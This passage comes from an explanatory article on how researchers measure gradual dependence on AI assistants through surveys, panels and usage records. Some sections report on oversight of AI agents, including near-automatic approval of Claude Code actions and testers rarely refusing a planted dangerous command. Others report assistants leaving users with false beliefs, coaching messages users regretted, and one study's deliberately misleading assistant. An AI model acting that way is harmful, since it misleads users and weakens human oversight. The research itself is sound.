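Participants' answers did change over time, since 45 of the 89 daily users said they felt more attached to the assistant at the end than at the start. One cried when saying goodbye to ChatGPT.

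A year later, Suh and colleagues found a clearer rise among the 114 people who answered again.

| | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence (5 to 20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
| Motivation to use AI (1 to 4) | 2.13 | 2.36 | 2.17 |
| Positive attitudes to AI (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes to AI (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |

Average dependence rose from 6.01 to 6.87, a change that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rise is small, roughly equal to each person raising one of their five answers by one point. Scores rose for 41% of people, and the average stayed close to 5, the lowest possible score.

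The other answers make the rise in dependence scores more believable. If people had only become more willing to agree with any statement about AI, their motivation and attitude scores should also have risen in the last year, but all three fell. Negative attitudes fell the most, so people hadn't turned against AI either. The parts of the dependence score that rose that year were excessive use and over-reliance, which people can judge without having tried to stop using AI.

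A survey of Chinese adolescents that used the same five questions had a similar result. According to Vasiliu, 17.1% of them were dependent at first and 24.2% were a semester later. However, the first round had 5,057 participants and the second had 3,843, so some of the increase could come from who stayed in the study.

Suh and colleagues had no usage records for the year in which the scores rose. They asked people how often they used AI but changed the question between rounds, so even the self-reported figures can't show whether use went up. It is therefore unclear whether the 41% had handed more of their work to AI or had only read more articles about people who do. It is also unclear how many of the other 59% had changed as much as the analyst without answering differently. Response shift, a change in how people use the scale, could have made the rise look larger or smaller than it was.

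Even if the rise is real, the participants may not have noticed it. They only had to say how things stood on the day they filled in each questionnaire. Someone who went from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" over 14 months might have said, if asked, that nothing had changed.

### Feelings more than work

In the last round, Suh and colleagues also gave people ten statements about problematic use, nine of them from Yu's scale. Only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint. The scores correlated at 0.69 with using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties, 0.44 with how often people used AI, and only 0.37 with using it for tasks and learning.

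One of the ten statements is about turning to AI when anxious, which could inflate the first figure. But emotional use still mattered when the researchers left that statement out. A high score therefore seems to be a stronger sign that someone relies on AI emotionally than that they rely on it at work.

Heavier use was also associated with higher self-rated dependence in a four-week trial that Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published in 2025. Milton and colleagues report that people who used the chatbot heavily, or felt socially drawn to it, rated themselves as more dependent. Vasiliu adds that heavy users were lonelier and spent less time with other people. People's ratings are evidently related to their behavior, but the correlation can't show which came first. People may have used the chatbot more because they already felt dependent.

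People describing dependence in their own words often mention doubting themselves. In *Large language models in daily life* (2026), a survey of 223 users, some described guilt, self-doubt and less confidence in their skills. Many others saw AI as a helpful tool they didn't need, and had deliberate strategies for staying competent. Some of Milton and colleagues' participants felt like impostors. One felt almost helpless without a chatbot, despite knowing they could learn new things without one.

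That participant distinguished between losing confidence and losing ability. People know best whether they feel less confident, but a programmer can lose confidence without losing skill, or the reverse. One study in Dagnino and colleagues' review found that dependent participants doubted their skills when they weren't allowed to use AI. Two others looked at effects on actual skills and got conflicting results.

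The students in *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students* also varied in how much they could say about their reliance on ChatGPT. One called using it a habit and said, "I completely depend on it." This is a good answer by the standards of habit research, where people usually attribute their habitual behavior to their mood. Other students were unsure how much they relied on it. Two said they didn't know what they would do without ChatGPT, which people normally say for emphasis, but these students may really not have known.

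### Heavy use and illness

In the 2025 article *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Víctor Ciudad-Fernández, Cora von Hammerstein and Joël Billieux objected to treating intensive ChatGPT use as an illness. As Suh and colleagues summarise the argument, researchers should first have clear evidence that people have lost control, are distressed, suffer negative consequences and function worse in daily life.

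*Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* contrasts a student who uses AI every day because it helps her learn with one who keeps asking it for reassurance because she doesn't trust her own decisions. Both students could send the same number of prompts.

Questions borrowed from other addiction scales make the problem worse. If researchers take a list of gaming addiction symptoms and replace "games" with "AI", some people will agree with some of the statements, and the results will look like addiction whether or not anyone is addicted. Vasiliu calls this a risk of conceptual tautology. Dagnino and colleagues likewise object that most scales assume problematic AI use resembles gambling or gaming, which researchers ought to test. Neither of the two main psychiatric diagnostic manuals recognises AI addiction.

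But some people do get into serious trouble. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on the same idol, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two sisterly characters and ruled out love as a topic, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. A questionnaire about lost sleep and escape from bad feelings would probably have identified him.

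Ciudad-Fernández and his colleagues make a strong case about diagnosis, and a clinic that followed their advice would be less likely to tell healthy people they are ill. But the same advice would make a questionnaire worse at finding practical dependence, so a single score can't do both jobs well. The questionnaire would count only people who were suffering, which would leave out the analyst, who is healthy and pleased with her assistant but may be unable to write a decent memo by Friday without it.

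### What people report and what they miss

People seem to report the parts of dependence they can feel or notice in their own behavior. They can say that they use AI many times a day, ask it first, feel uneasy without it or trust themselves less than they did. Some, like the programmer who now mostly reviews code, can also say how their work has changed. People are much less likely to report a loss that hasn't caused them trouble yet, and the usual questions give them few chances to do so.

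Researchers could add questions about working without the assistant, which even a contented user can answer. They might ask an analyst when she last wrote a memo without it, how long it took and whether she could do it again by Friday. Her answer to the last question would be a guess, but if she says she last wrote one alone in April, the researchers will at least know how old the evidence for that guess is.

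## What can repeated surveys show that a single survey cannot?

Asking the analyst when she last wrote a memo alone is useful, but one answer can't show whether she is changing. To study how AI use affects people, researchers can compare heavy and light users in one survey (a cross-sectional study) or question the same people several times (a longitudinal study, or panel). A single survey is quicker and cheaper, but it can suggest harm where there is none and miss harm that has occurred.

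### Three firms and one writing test

Suppose three investment firms give their analysts the same writing test two years running. Nobody may use AI during the test, and the table shows the average marks out of 100.

| Firm | Heavy AI users, last year → this year | Light AI users, last year → this year | Gap this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 → 60 | 70 → 70 | 10 points |
| B | 75 → 65 | 75 → 65 | None |
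| C | 80 → 70 | 70 → 70 | None |

Nobody's writing at firm A has got worse, while the heavy users at firms B and C have lost 10 points. A consultant who sees only this year's marks might instead conclude that AI has harmed writing at firm A but not at firms B and C.

The gap at firm A could be due to reverse causation, with weak writers turning to AI because they found writing hard. It could also be due to selection, where something else determines both who uses AI heavily and who writes well. For example, the firm may have given AI to a department that mostly produces tables and gets little practice at prose. A third possibility is a cohort difference, meaning a difference between people born or trained at different times. If the heavy users are mostly recent graduates, they might have scored lower than colleagues with 20 years' practice even without AI.

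At firm C, the best writers took up AI first. Their marks this year are level with everyone else's, so those marks alone don't reveal the harm to their writing.

Last year's marks show the decline at firm B but not its cause. Perhaps even light use of AI weakens people's writing, or perhaps the firm dismissed an editor who used to teach everyone. Marks from analysts who never use AI would help distinguish these explanations.

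### What single surveys can support

For *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) surveyed and interviewed 666 people and found that frequent users of AI tools were weaker at critical thinking. He attributes this largely to cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool. In *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading*, Dolan (2025) reports that the link was especially strong among younger people.

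Gerlich may be right that AI use weakens critical thinking, but his data would look much the same if people who dislike hard thinking were drawn to AI. Younger participants also relied on AI more and had lower critical thinking scores than older ones, so some of the correlation could be a cohort difference. Data on offloading can't establish the direction either. If a researcher measures AI use, offloading and critical thinking at one time, a model in which weak thinking leads to offloading and then to AI use can fit as well as one in which AI use leads to offloading and then to weak thinking. The study does support the claim that frequent users and weak critical thinkers are often the same people, which a teacher might want to know whatever the cause.

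For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information. The workers gave 936 examples of tasks they had done with AI and compared the effort of thinking critically with and without it. They mostly said it took less effort with AI. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves.

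Each respondent compared doing a task with AI to doing the same task alone, so differences between people can't explain why they reported less effort. But they had to imagine doing the task alone. People may also put less effort into a task without losing the ability to do it themselves. The survey is good evidence about how work with AI feels. BambooHR's *New Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon survey suggests cognitive decline from AI over-use* goes much further than that in its title, because nobody can establish a decline without an earlier measurement.

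Gallup's survey of young people was far larger, with more than 16,000 respondents aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they can't determine whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether other circumstances explain the link. Even a much larger sample would not let them distinguish between these explanations.

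The survey is much better evidence of how common AI use is. Only 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. The survey also suggests that a charity for lonely teenagers should expect to meet many who talk to AI, and the charity can prepare for that without knowing the cause.

A single survey can also ask people directly about change. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), 20% of 1,106 workers said that AI now handled at least one task they used to give to a coworker or contractor. People probably remember that kind of change fairly well because another person stopped getting the work. The analyst's change was probably harder to remember, because she handed over her own first drafts and nobody else was waiting for them.

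Some organisations repeat a survey without following particular people. In 2026, Gallup found that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. The age group as a whole has become more negative, but these figures can't show whether 11% of young adults adopted this view in the last year, or whether 30% adopted it and 19% dropped it. The members of the group also change as people age, so an 18-year-old in the 2026 survey would have been too young for the 2024 one.

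### Who changed first

Following the same people can show which change came first. The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. They found some evidence that people who began using chatbots more for company later felt more emotionally isolated. On a broader measure of how connected people felt to others, those who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

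Both explanations of the loneliness gap in Gallup's survey could therefore be partly right. The results also depended on how the researchers measured loneliness, and the measure that suggested harm from chatbots consisted of a single question.

Researchers often analyse panel surveys with a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. Suppose Maya usually talks to a chatbot for ten hours a week and rates her loneliness 7 out of 10, while Leo usually talks to one for an hour a week and rates his 2. The difference between them may go back to childhood, before either used a chatbot. The model estimates each person's usual levels of chatbot use and loneliness (the random intercepts) and sets aside these stable differences between people.

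The model then measures departures from those usual levels. Maya might spend 13 hours a week with the chatbot in the second wave, or round, of the panel and rate her loneliness 8 in the third, while Leo stays at his usual levels throughout. If many people follow Maya's pattern, heavier use than usual predicts greater loneliness than usual at the next wave. The model also estimates, at the same time, whether people who feel lonelier than usual later use the chatbot more. It accounts for the tendency of unusual use or loneliness in one wave to carry over into the next.

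Such a model still has trouble with gradual dependence. It usually measures how far each person is from the group's average at that wave, so if everyone's skill falls by 10 points, as at firm B, the decline doesn't show up. Researchers would have to look at the averages to see it. The model also assumes that people have a usual level, but someone who drifts steadily all year, as the analyst did, doesn't have one. Researchers can add a separate trend for each person if they have enough waves to estimate it.

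Even the right order of events doesn't prove a cause. Maya might have lost her job, filled the empty hours with the chatbot and begun to miss her colleagues two months later. To rule this out, researchers have to decide who uses AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again.

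Most of these participants (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity, so the result isn't just about people who treat it as a friend. Some asked other people for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Participants knew what they had given up and rated their own loneliness, so their expectations could have influenced the result. But random assignment makes it very unlikely that the result arose because lonelier people chose to use more AI.

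### Subtracting one rating from another

Psychologists use the word reliability for the share of variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them, as opposed to random error. A questionnaire can be fairly reliable each time people answer it and still give a poor measure of how much each person has changed. If scores vary equally in both waves and are equally reliable, and the errors in the two waves are unrelated, then:

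reliability of the change = (reliability − correlation between waves) ÷ (1 − correlation between waves)

If a dependence questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and people's scores in two waves correlate at 0.7, the reliability of the change in scores is (0.8 − 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7), or 0.33. So two thirds of the variation in how much people seem to have changed is random error.

If the scores in each wave have a variance of 1, random error makes up 0.2 of it. When a researcher subtracts one score from the other, the two errors add up to 0.4. The variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7, or 0.6, where 0.7 is the correlation between the waves, so only 0.2 of that 0.6 reflects real differences in how much people changed. The original scores were reliable mostly because some people are always more dependent than others, and subtraction removes those stable differences.

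If scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, the score of a person who hasn't changed will still shift by half a point or more about four times in ten. A shift would have to be about 1.2 points to rule out chance at the usual 95% level.

Averages are much more precise than individual scores because random errors largely cancel out. With 500 people and the same questionnaire, researchers could estimate the average change to within about 0.07 points. They can therefore use a panel to show that a group has become slightly more dependent, even when they can't identify which members have. For the same reason, the average rise that Suh and colleagues found over 14 months is more trustworthy than their finding that 41% of people's scores rose.

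People may have changed even when the reliability of the measured change is low. If everyone became more dependent by the same amount, the reliability of the change would be zero, because people's changes wouldn't differ, but the average would still rise. Researchers who want to study individuals can ask more questions or add more waves, then fit a trend to each person's answers instead of subtracting the first from the last.

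### Six waves of questions about delegating

A study that surveyed over 1,000 people in the United States six times in ten months found that they became less willing to delegate tasks to AI or disclose information to it, according to the podcast network WRKdefined. The decline was pronounced for personal tasks, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed relatively stable. WRKdefined's summary does not include figures for the size of the decline.

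The design matches a panel run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM) in Tübingen, Germany, so the two are very probably the same study. According to IWM's *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, the six waves ran from September 2024 to July 2025. The first wave included questions about eight writing tasks, from a work email to a condolence card.

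WRKdefined's summary interprets the decline as calibration, with people learning what AI is good for and adjusting. Someone might let AI write one condolence card, find the result hollow and write the next one herself. The decline is evidence against the idea that people always become more willing to rely on AI as they get used to it. But the analyst wouldn't stand out in such a panel, because her memos are professional writing, and willingness to use AI for that hardly changed.

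Many participants also dropped out. Henestrosa (2025), in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*, a draft description of the panel, gives these numbers:

| Wave | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,007 | 768 | 658 | 611 | 564 | 514 |
| Average age | 38.7 | 39.4 | 39.9 | 40.1 | 40.4 | 40.4 |

Participants gave their age only in the first wave, so the average age rose because younger people were more likely to drop out. The share of AI users stayed at about 76%, which is reassuring, but AI users can still differ greatly in how willing they are to delegate.

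Dropout alone can make it look as if people have changed. Suppose half of 1,000 people rate their willingness to delegate at 4 and the other half at 2, for an average of 3. If 300 of those who answered 4 and 200 of those who answered 2 drop out, the average falls to 2.8 although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing only the people who answered both times, but they still won't know how those who dropped out changed. People who let AI take over more and more of their work might also be more likely to drop out, because they lose patience with filling in questionnaires themselves.

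IWM at first planned to invite only people who had taken part in the previous wave. After the third wave, it invited everyone from the first wave again. According to IWM's *Data for the HMC (Human Machine Communication) project*, the researchers wanted more variety because many non-users had remained non-users and few participants saw AI as a social actor. The change gave them more data, but the later waves then included people who had missed a round, whom the original plan would have excluded.

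Answering the same questions repeatedly can also change people, an effect that survey researchers call panel conditioning. Someone who has never thought about whether AI should write a condolence card may decide the idea is distasteful after considering it several times. Participants may also get tired, and Henestrosa lists fatigue as a limitation, especially in the longest waves. Researchers could check for both effects by putting the same questions to new people at each wave. The people who rejoined IWM's panel had answered fewer times, so they provide a partial check, but they may differ in other ways from those who never missed a wave.

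The AI changed during the study. The first wave took place in early September 2024, days before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Participants rated their "favourite" AI, which they could choose anew each time. The fifth questionnaire, IWM's *AI Trends Wave5 Survey*, counted Siri and Alexa as well as ChatGPT and Claude. Someone who rated Siri in one wave and ChatGPT in the next could give very different answers even if their trust in each assistant stayed the same. IWM chose American participants partly because Apple was about to release new AI features in the US, and it hoped to observe their effects.

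Researchers also have to guess how long to wait between waves. Five weeks may have been too short for the experiment that preceded Suh and colleagues' follow-up. If researchers wait too long, they can miss a change that reverses. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people's average rating of an AI companion's intelligence was 5.55 in the first of four waves, then 4.75, 5.07 and 5.30. Researchers who had asked only in the first and last waves would have found a drop of 0.25 points and missed the earlier drop of 0.80.

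IWM's two-month gaps between surveys seem reasonable for tracking opinions about AI, but they would be too long to catch a user who becomes uneasy during an outage and forgets about it a week later. The panel may also have been too short to detect a slow loss of skill.

### Willingness and behaviour

People can become less willing to delegate and still delegate more. Their employer may require AI, a deadline may leave them no time to write without it, or they may form a habit before they consider what they would prefer. Gallup notes that young Americans became more negative about AI while adopting it. In a study by Yu and colleagues, participants used a chatbot more often than other people said they would want to for the same tasks.

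IWM's *When and how do we decide to use AI?* (2026) summarises a doctoral thesis by Nico Ehrhardt, one of the panel's researchers. He found that perceived usefulness, trust, willingness to delegate and actual use are related but distinct. People sometimes preferred an AI to a human expert even though they generally considered AI less trustworthy and riskier. A falling willingness score is therefore some evidence that people will delegate less, but they could easily delegate just as much or more on a particular task.

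The panel's data could show whether people who became more willing to delegate went on to do so. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes a plan to test this by comparing each participant with their own average. The final wave asked how many tasks participants had completed with AI and how it had affected their skills. But these were self-reports too, so a match would show that people's answers agree, which could happen even if both were wrong.

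*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), by contrast, cites longitudinal studies in which people became more willing to delegate as AI improved. It also notes that stated preferences may not match what people decide during a task. The results may differ from those of IWM's panel because the tasks differed, since people could easily become more willing to delegate a difficult calculation and less willing to delegate a letter to a friend.

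Researchers could measure willingness and behaviour together. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes recording each transfer of control between a person and an AI during a task, and asking about trust before the task, at set points during it or after a planned failure. Someone who says she trusts the AI less after it fails, but immediately hands it the next step, would show how much a person's trust rating can differ from her behaviour.

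### The same flawed question, six times

If someone had asked the analyst every two months how often she used AI for her memos, she would have truthfully answered "once a week" all six times, and they would have learned no more about her drafts than from asking once.

Repeating a question helps with some errors. If the analyst always rates her unaided writing two points too high, the error cancels out when researchers subtract one rating from another. But her error may grow as her skill declines. If her writing goes from 7 to 5 and she rates it 8 both times, her ratings show no change. Response shift, a change in how she uses the scale, can also hide the decline.

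High reliability doesn't protect against this. According to IWM's *Database API Reference*, the panel included 18 factual questions about AI and asked participants how confident they were in their knowledge. The confidence ratings had a reliability of about 0.93 in every wave, while the scores on the factual questions had a reliability of 0.27 to 0.35. IWM used Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how well answers to related questions agree. Participants were very consistent in rating their own knowledge, but that isn't evidence that they knew as much as they thought.

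Participants in the panel also rated how well they solve problems without AI, again with high reliability (0.88 to 0.93). A drop in those ratings over ten months would suggest that participants had lost confidence in their unaided ability. To learn whether the ability itself had declined, IWM would have had to test their problem-solving without AI in the first and last waves.

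## What can usage records reveal that asking cannot?

The analyst could answer "once a week" in every survey even as her requests changed. In January she pasted in a finished memo for correction, and by September she was pasting in figures with two lines of instruction. A researcher who read both requests in her chat history could see the difference even if the analyst had never noticed it.

Usage records show only what a person typed and clicked, not why she did it or what she could have done without the assistant. A user who accepts an answer unread leaves the same record as one who can tell at a glance that it is right.

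### Signals to follow in one person

Dependence develops within a person, so the most useful comparison is between a user's current records and her earlier ones. At least five signals could be worth tracking, though none proves dependence.

| Signal | How it might appear in the records | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking before trying | The first message contains the raw task, where it used to contain a draft | She now makes her first attempt on paper or in another program |
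| Accepting without edits | She copies whole answers or approves code unchanged | The answers have improved, or she edits them after pasting |
| Checking sources less | She opens fewer links and seldom asks where a claim comes from | She checked for months and found few errors, or she checks in another browser |
| Handing over whole tasks | One request replaces a string of smaller ones | A new model can do the whole task, and she has more important work to do |
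| Spread to new kinds of decision | Someone who asked only about spreadsheets starts asking about his landlord, then his marriage | His life has changed, or he is curious what the assistant will say |

A rising acceptance rate is weak evidence of dependence unless researchers also know how often the assistant is wrong. Say a user once accepted 80 of every 100 answers and now accepts 95. If 20 in every 100 are still wrong, she must be accepting at least 15 wrong answers. But if the assistant has improved and only 5 in 100 are now wrong, she could have judged every answer correctly both times. Her acceptance rate is the same in either case, so someone has to check the answers to tell which is happening.

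Product changes can also shift a signal for all users at once. If a new version adds a button that inserts the whole answer into a document, unedited acceptance will probably jump on the day of release. A gradual rise over months, with no such release, is more likely to come from a change in the user.

### Letting an agent work without approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of how people supervise Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. When Anthropic collected the data, the program by default asked users to approve each action, but they could switch to approving everything automatically. In these records, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions.

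Experienced users also interrupted Claude more. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

One interpretation is that users grow used to good results and stop checking each step, so problems go further before they notice and they have to interrupt more often. The other, which Anthropic favours, is that experienced users target their oversight better. Someone who approves every command seldom needs to interrupt because she can refuse the next one, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to watch it and step in when it goes wrong.

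The rise in interruptions is some evidence for the second reading, since a user who had stopped paying attention altogether would not interrupt. But people interrupt for many reasons. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% came from users who already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. That is also fair, because the rise from 5% to 9%, though nearly a doubling, adds only four interruptions per hundred turns.

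To choose between the readings, researchers would need to know whether people interrupt at the right moments. Suppose that 10 of every 100 turns go wrong. A new user who interrupts five times, always when something has gone wrong, catches half the problems. An experienced user who interrupts nine times, but six of those times because she is tired of waiting, catches at most three, so she oversees less even though she interrupts more.

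The first reading also assumes that new users were vigilant. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also had an outside firm run sessions with 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. If regular users behave like these testers, someone who switches to automatic approval may be giving up very little checking.

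The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more other requests. It looks like approval became automatic within a single session. But the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not damage anything of theirs.

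Users seem to look harder at bigger decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This is consistent with better-targeted oversight, at least for decisions presented as a plan. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was handing approval of individual actions to an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people are bad at approving them.

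Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in this automatic mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Before then, users had to decide to stop approving each action, but now they may have stopped only because they never opened the settings. A researcher who plotted automatic approval across 2026 would see a jump in August caused by the new default rather than by a change in users' trust or habits.

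### Who changed and who stayed

Even before the default changed, the rise from 20% to over 40% did not necessarily mean that individual users had changed. Anthropic's curve compares users with few sessions to users with many, and those aren't all the same people. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it was published on 18 February 2026, so reaching 750 sessions took an average of about five a day. Most programmers who use the tool now and then could not have appeared at that end of the curve, however their habits developed.

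The curve could rise without anybody changing how they work. Suppose that 100 people sign up, of whom 20 approve everything automatically from the first day and 80 never do. The first group likes the tool, and 16 of the 20 reach 750 sessions, compared with only 24 of the 80 in the second group. The share of users who approve everything automatically would then rise from 20% at the start (20 of 100) to 40% at 750 sessions (16 of 40).

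Averages over all users can be wrong in the other direction. Suppose that a service has 100 users who let the agent work without approval in 20% of sessions, and a year later they do so in 40%. Meanwhile 900 new people join, who do so in 20%. The average is now:

(100 × 40% + 900 × 20%) ÷ 1,000 = 22%

All of the original users have doubled their rate, but a company that looked only at the average would see a rise of two percentage points.

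New users probably masked a change in how existing users worked with Claude Code, whose user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Anthropic says it would expect this of a fast-growing product, because newcomers give the agent less freedom. Only the longest turns, those in the top 0.1%, changed much, going from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January.

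Researchers could find out who had changed by looking up what the people who reached 750 sessions did in their first 50. If they used automatic approval in 20% of those early sessions, they changed. If they already used it in 40%, they had always worked that way, and the others left or used the tool less. Anthropic can link a person's sessions in Claude Code, so it has the data for this comparison.

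Following the same people over time also has a problem, because the models improve while the users gain experience. A user may approve more of an agent's actions in February than in October because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Comparing new and experienced users in the same month avoids this problem, but the two groups may differ in more than experience. Researchers need both comparisons, and can be more confident if the two agree.

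A large dataset can't reveal gradual dependence if it contains too little about each person. A later Anthropic report on how people use Claude Code drew on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That is enough data to describe what programmers ask for, but an average of 1.7 sessions per person is far too few to show how an individual's use changed over time.

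### Conversations read one at a time

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that an assistant was undermining people's own judgement in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. It examined whether a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, whether they were handing over moral judgements, and whether they were handing over decisions or actions that ought to reflect their own values.

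A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three. It also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely, including reliance and dependency. The table paraphrases two of the scales.

| Rating | Handing over decisions and actions | Reliance and dependency |
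|---|---|---|
| None | The user stays in charge, and the AI helps with technical or minor tasks | AI is one tool among many, and the user manages normally without it |
| Mild | The user asks for direction on small things, such as whether to send a message now | The user checks with it habitually, or feels some discomfort without it |
| Moderate | The user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions | The user has difficulty functioning without it and is distressed when it is unavailable |
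| Severe | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | The user can't function without it, and may say so |

Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for handing over moral judgements, and 1 in 6,000 for handing over actions. Severe reliance appeared in about 1 in 2,500. Mild cases of the first three were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

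The ratings are approximate. In a test, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. But that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues caution against reading the results as precise estimates.

The dependency label also relies heavily on what users say in the chat. One group of severe cases included people who told Claude that they couldn't make a decision alone, asked whether to shower or eat first, and worried about running out of messages. Someone who writes "I can't get through my day without you" has given an unprompted self-report, which has the advantage that no survey question suggested the answer. But a person who hasn't noticed her dependence won't mention it to the assistant or to a researcher. The analyst's September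 request, which consisted of figures and two lines of instruction, would almost certainly have been rated "none", if it had passed the first screening at all.

The researchers also left out much of what deskilling covers. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values. By their definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered. That is defensible, but it means that low rates of disempowerment don't imply low rates of deskilling.

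Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, partly to protect users' privacy, so their figures don't show how many people were affected. If 1,000 people have 25 conversations each, and 1 in 2,500 conversations shows severe reliance, there are 10 such conversations. They could come from 10 different people (1% of users) or from one person (0.1%). The rate per conversation is the same in both cases, though the second might be more worrying for that person.

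A researcher who sees only one conversation will also seldom find a hint of how the same person used the assistant six months earlier. In *RealCompanion*, a collection of long-running chats with an AI companion (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026), only 3.4% of a random sample of users' messages needed anything from outside the current thread.

### Satisfied users and regretful ones

Claude.ai users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues found that, among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs up than conversations in general. Users seem to like these conversations, at least at the time, so satisfaction surveys would be a poor way to find them.

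In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values got fewer thumbs up than average, which is unsurprising because regret was often the reason a conversation was put in this category.

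By contrast, people who appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated their conversations better than average, and most continued to believe it. Like the students who forgot they had ever favoured busing, a person whose view has changed may see no reason to complain.

These cases are probably only a fraction of the total. A user who sends a drafted message and regrets it the next day is counted only if she returns to the same conversation and tells Claude, and she is at least as likely to tell a friend instead.

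The researchers also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This result comes from over 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, because Anthropic keeps those longer than ordinary conversations.

A change in which conversations people rate could produce such a rise. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 30 are risky and 500 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model cuts the complaints to 200, only 700 rated conversations remain, and the same 30 risky ones make up 4.3% instead of 3%. Anthropic mentions this possibility, and also that people may have become more comfortable discussing personal matters. The rise also occurred within personal subjects, so an increase in conversations on those subjects can't be the only cause, but this doesn't rule out either of the other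 explanations.

### Planting errors

Researchers who study ordinary records usually don't know which of the assistant's answers were wrong, but they can avoid this problem by planting errors. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 participants recruited from two universities an assistant instructed to mislead them.

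The participants did three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each. They ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The assistant gave a wrong ranking, included 11 errors in the summary and 20 in the travel advice, and defended its mistakes if anyone objected. For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in a participant's final answer. For the rankings, they compared how well each person did with and without the assistant.

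Meanwhile a browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. The researchers cut these records into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, had software group similar stretches, and looked for groups that came mostly from people with high or low overreliance. They describe five patterns:

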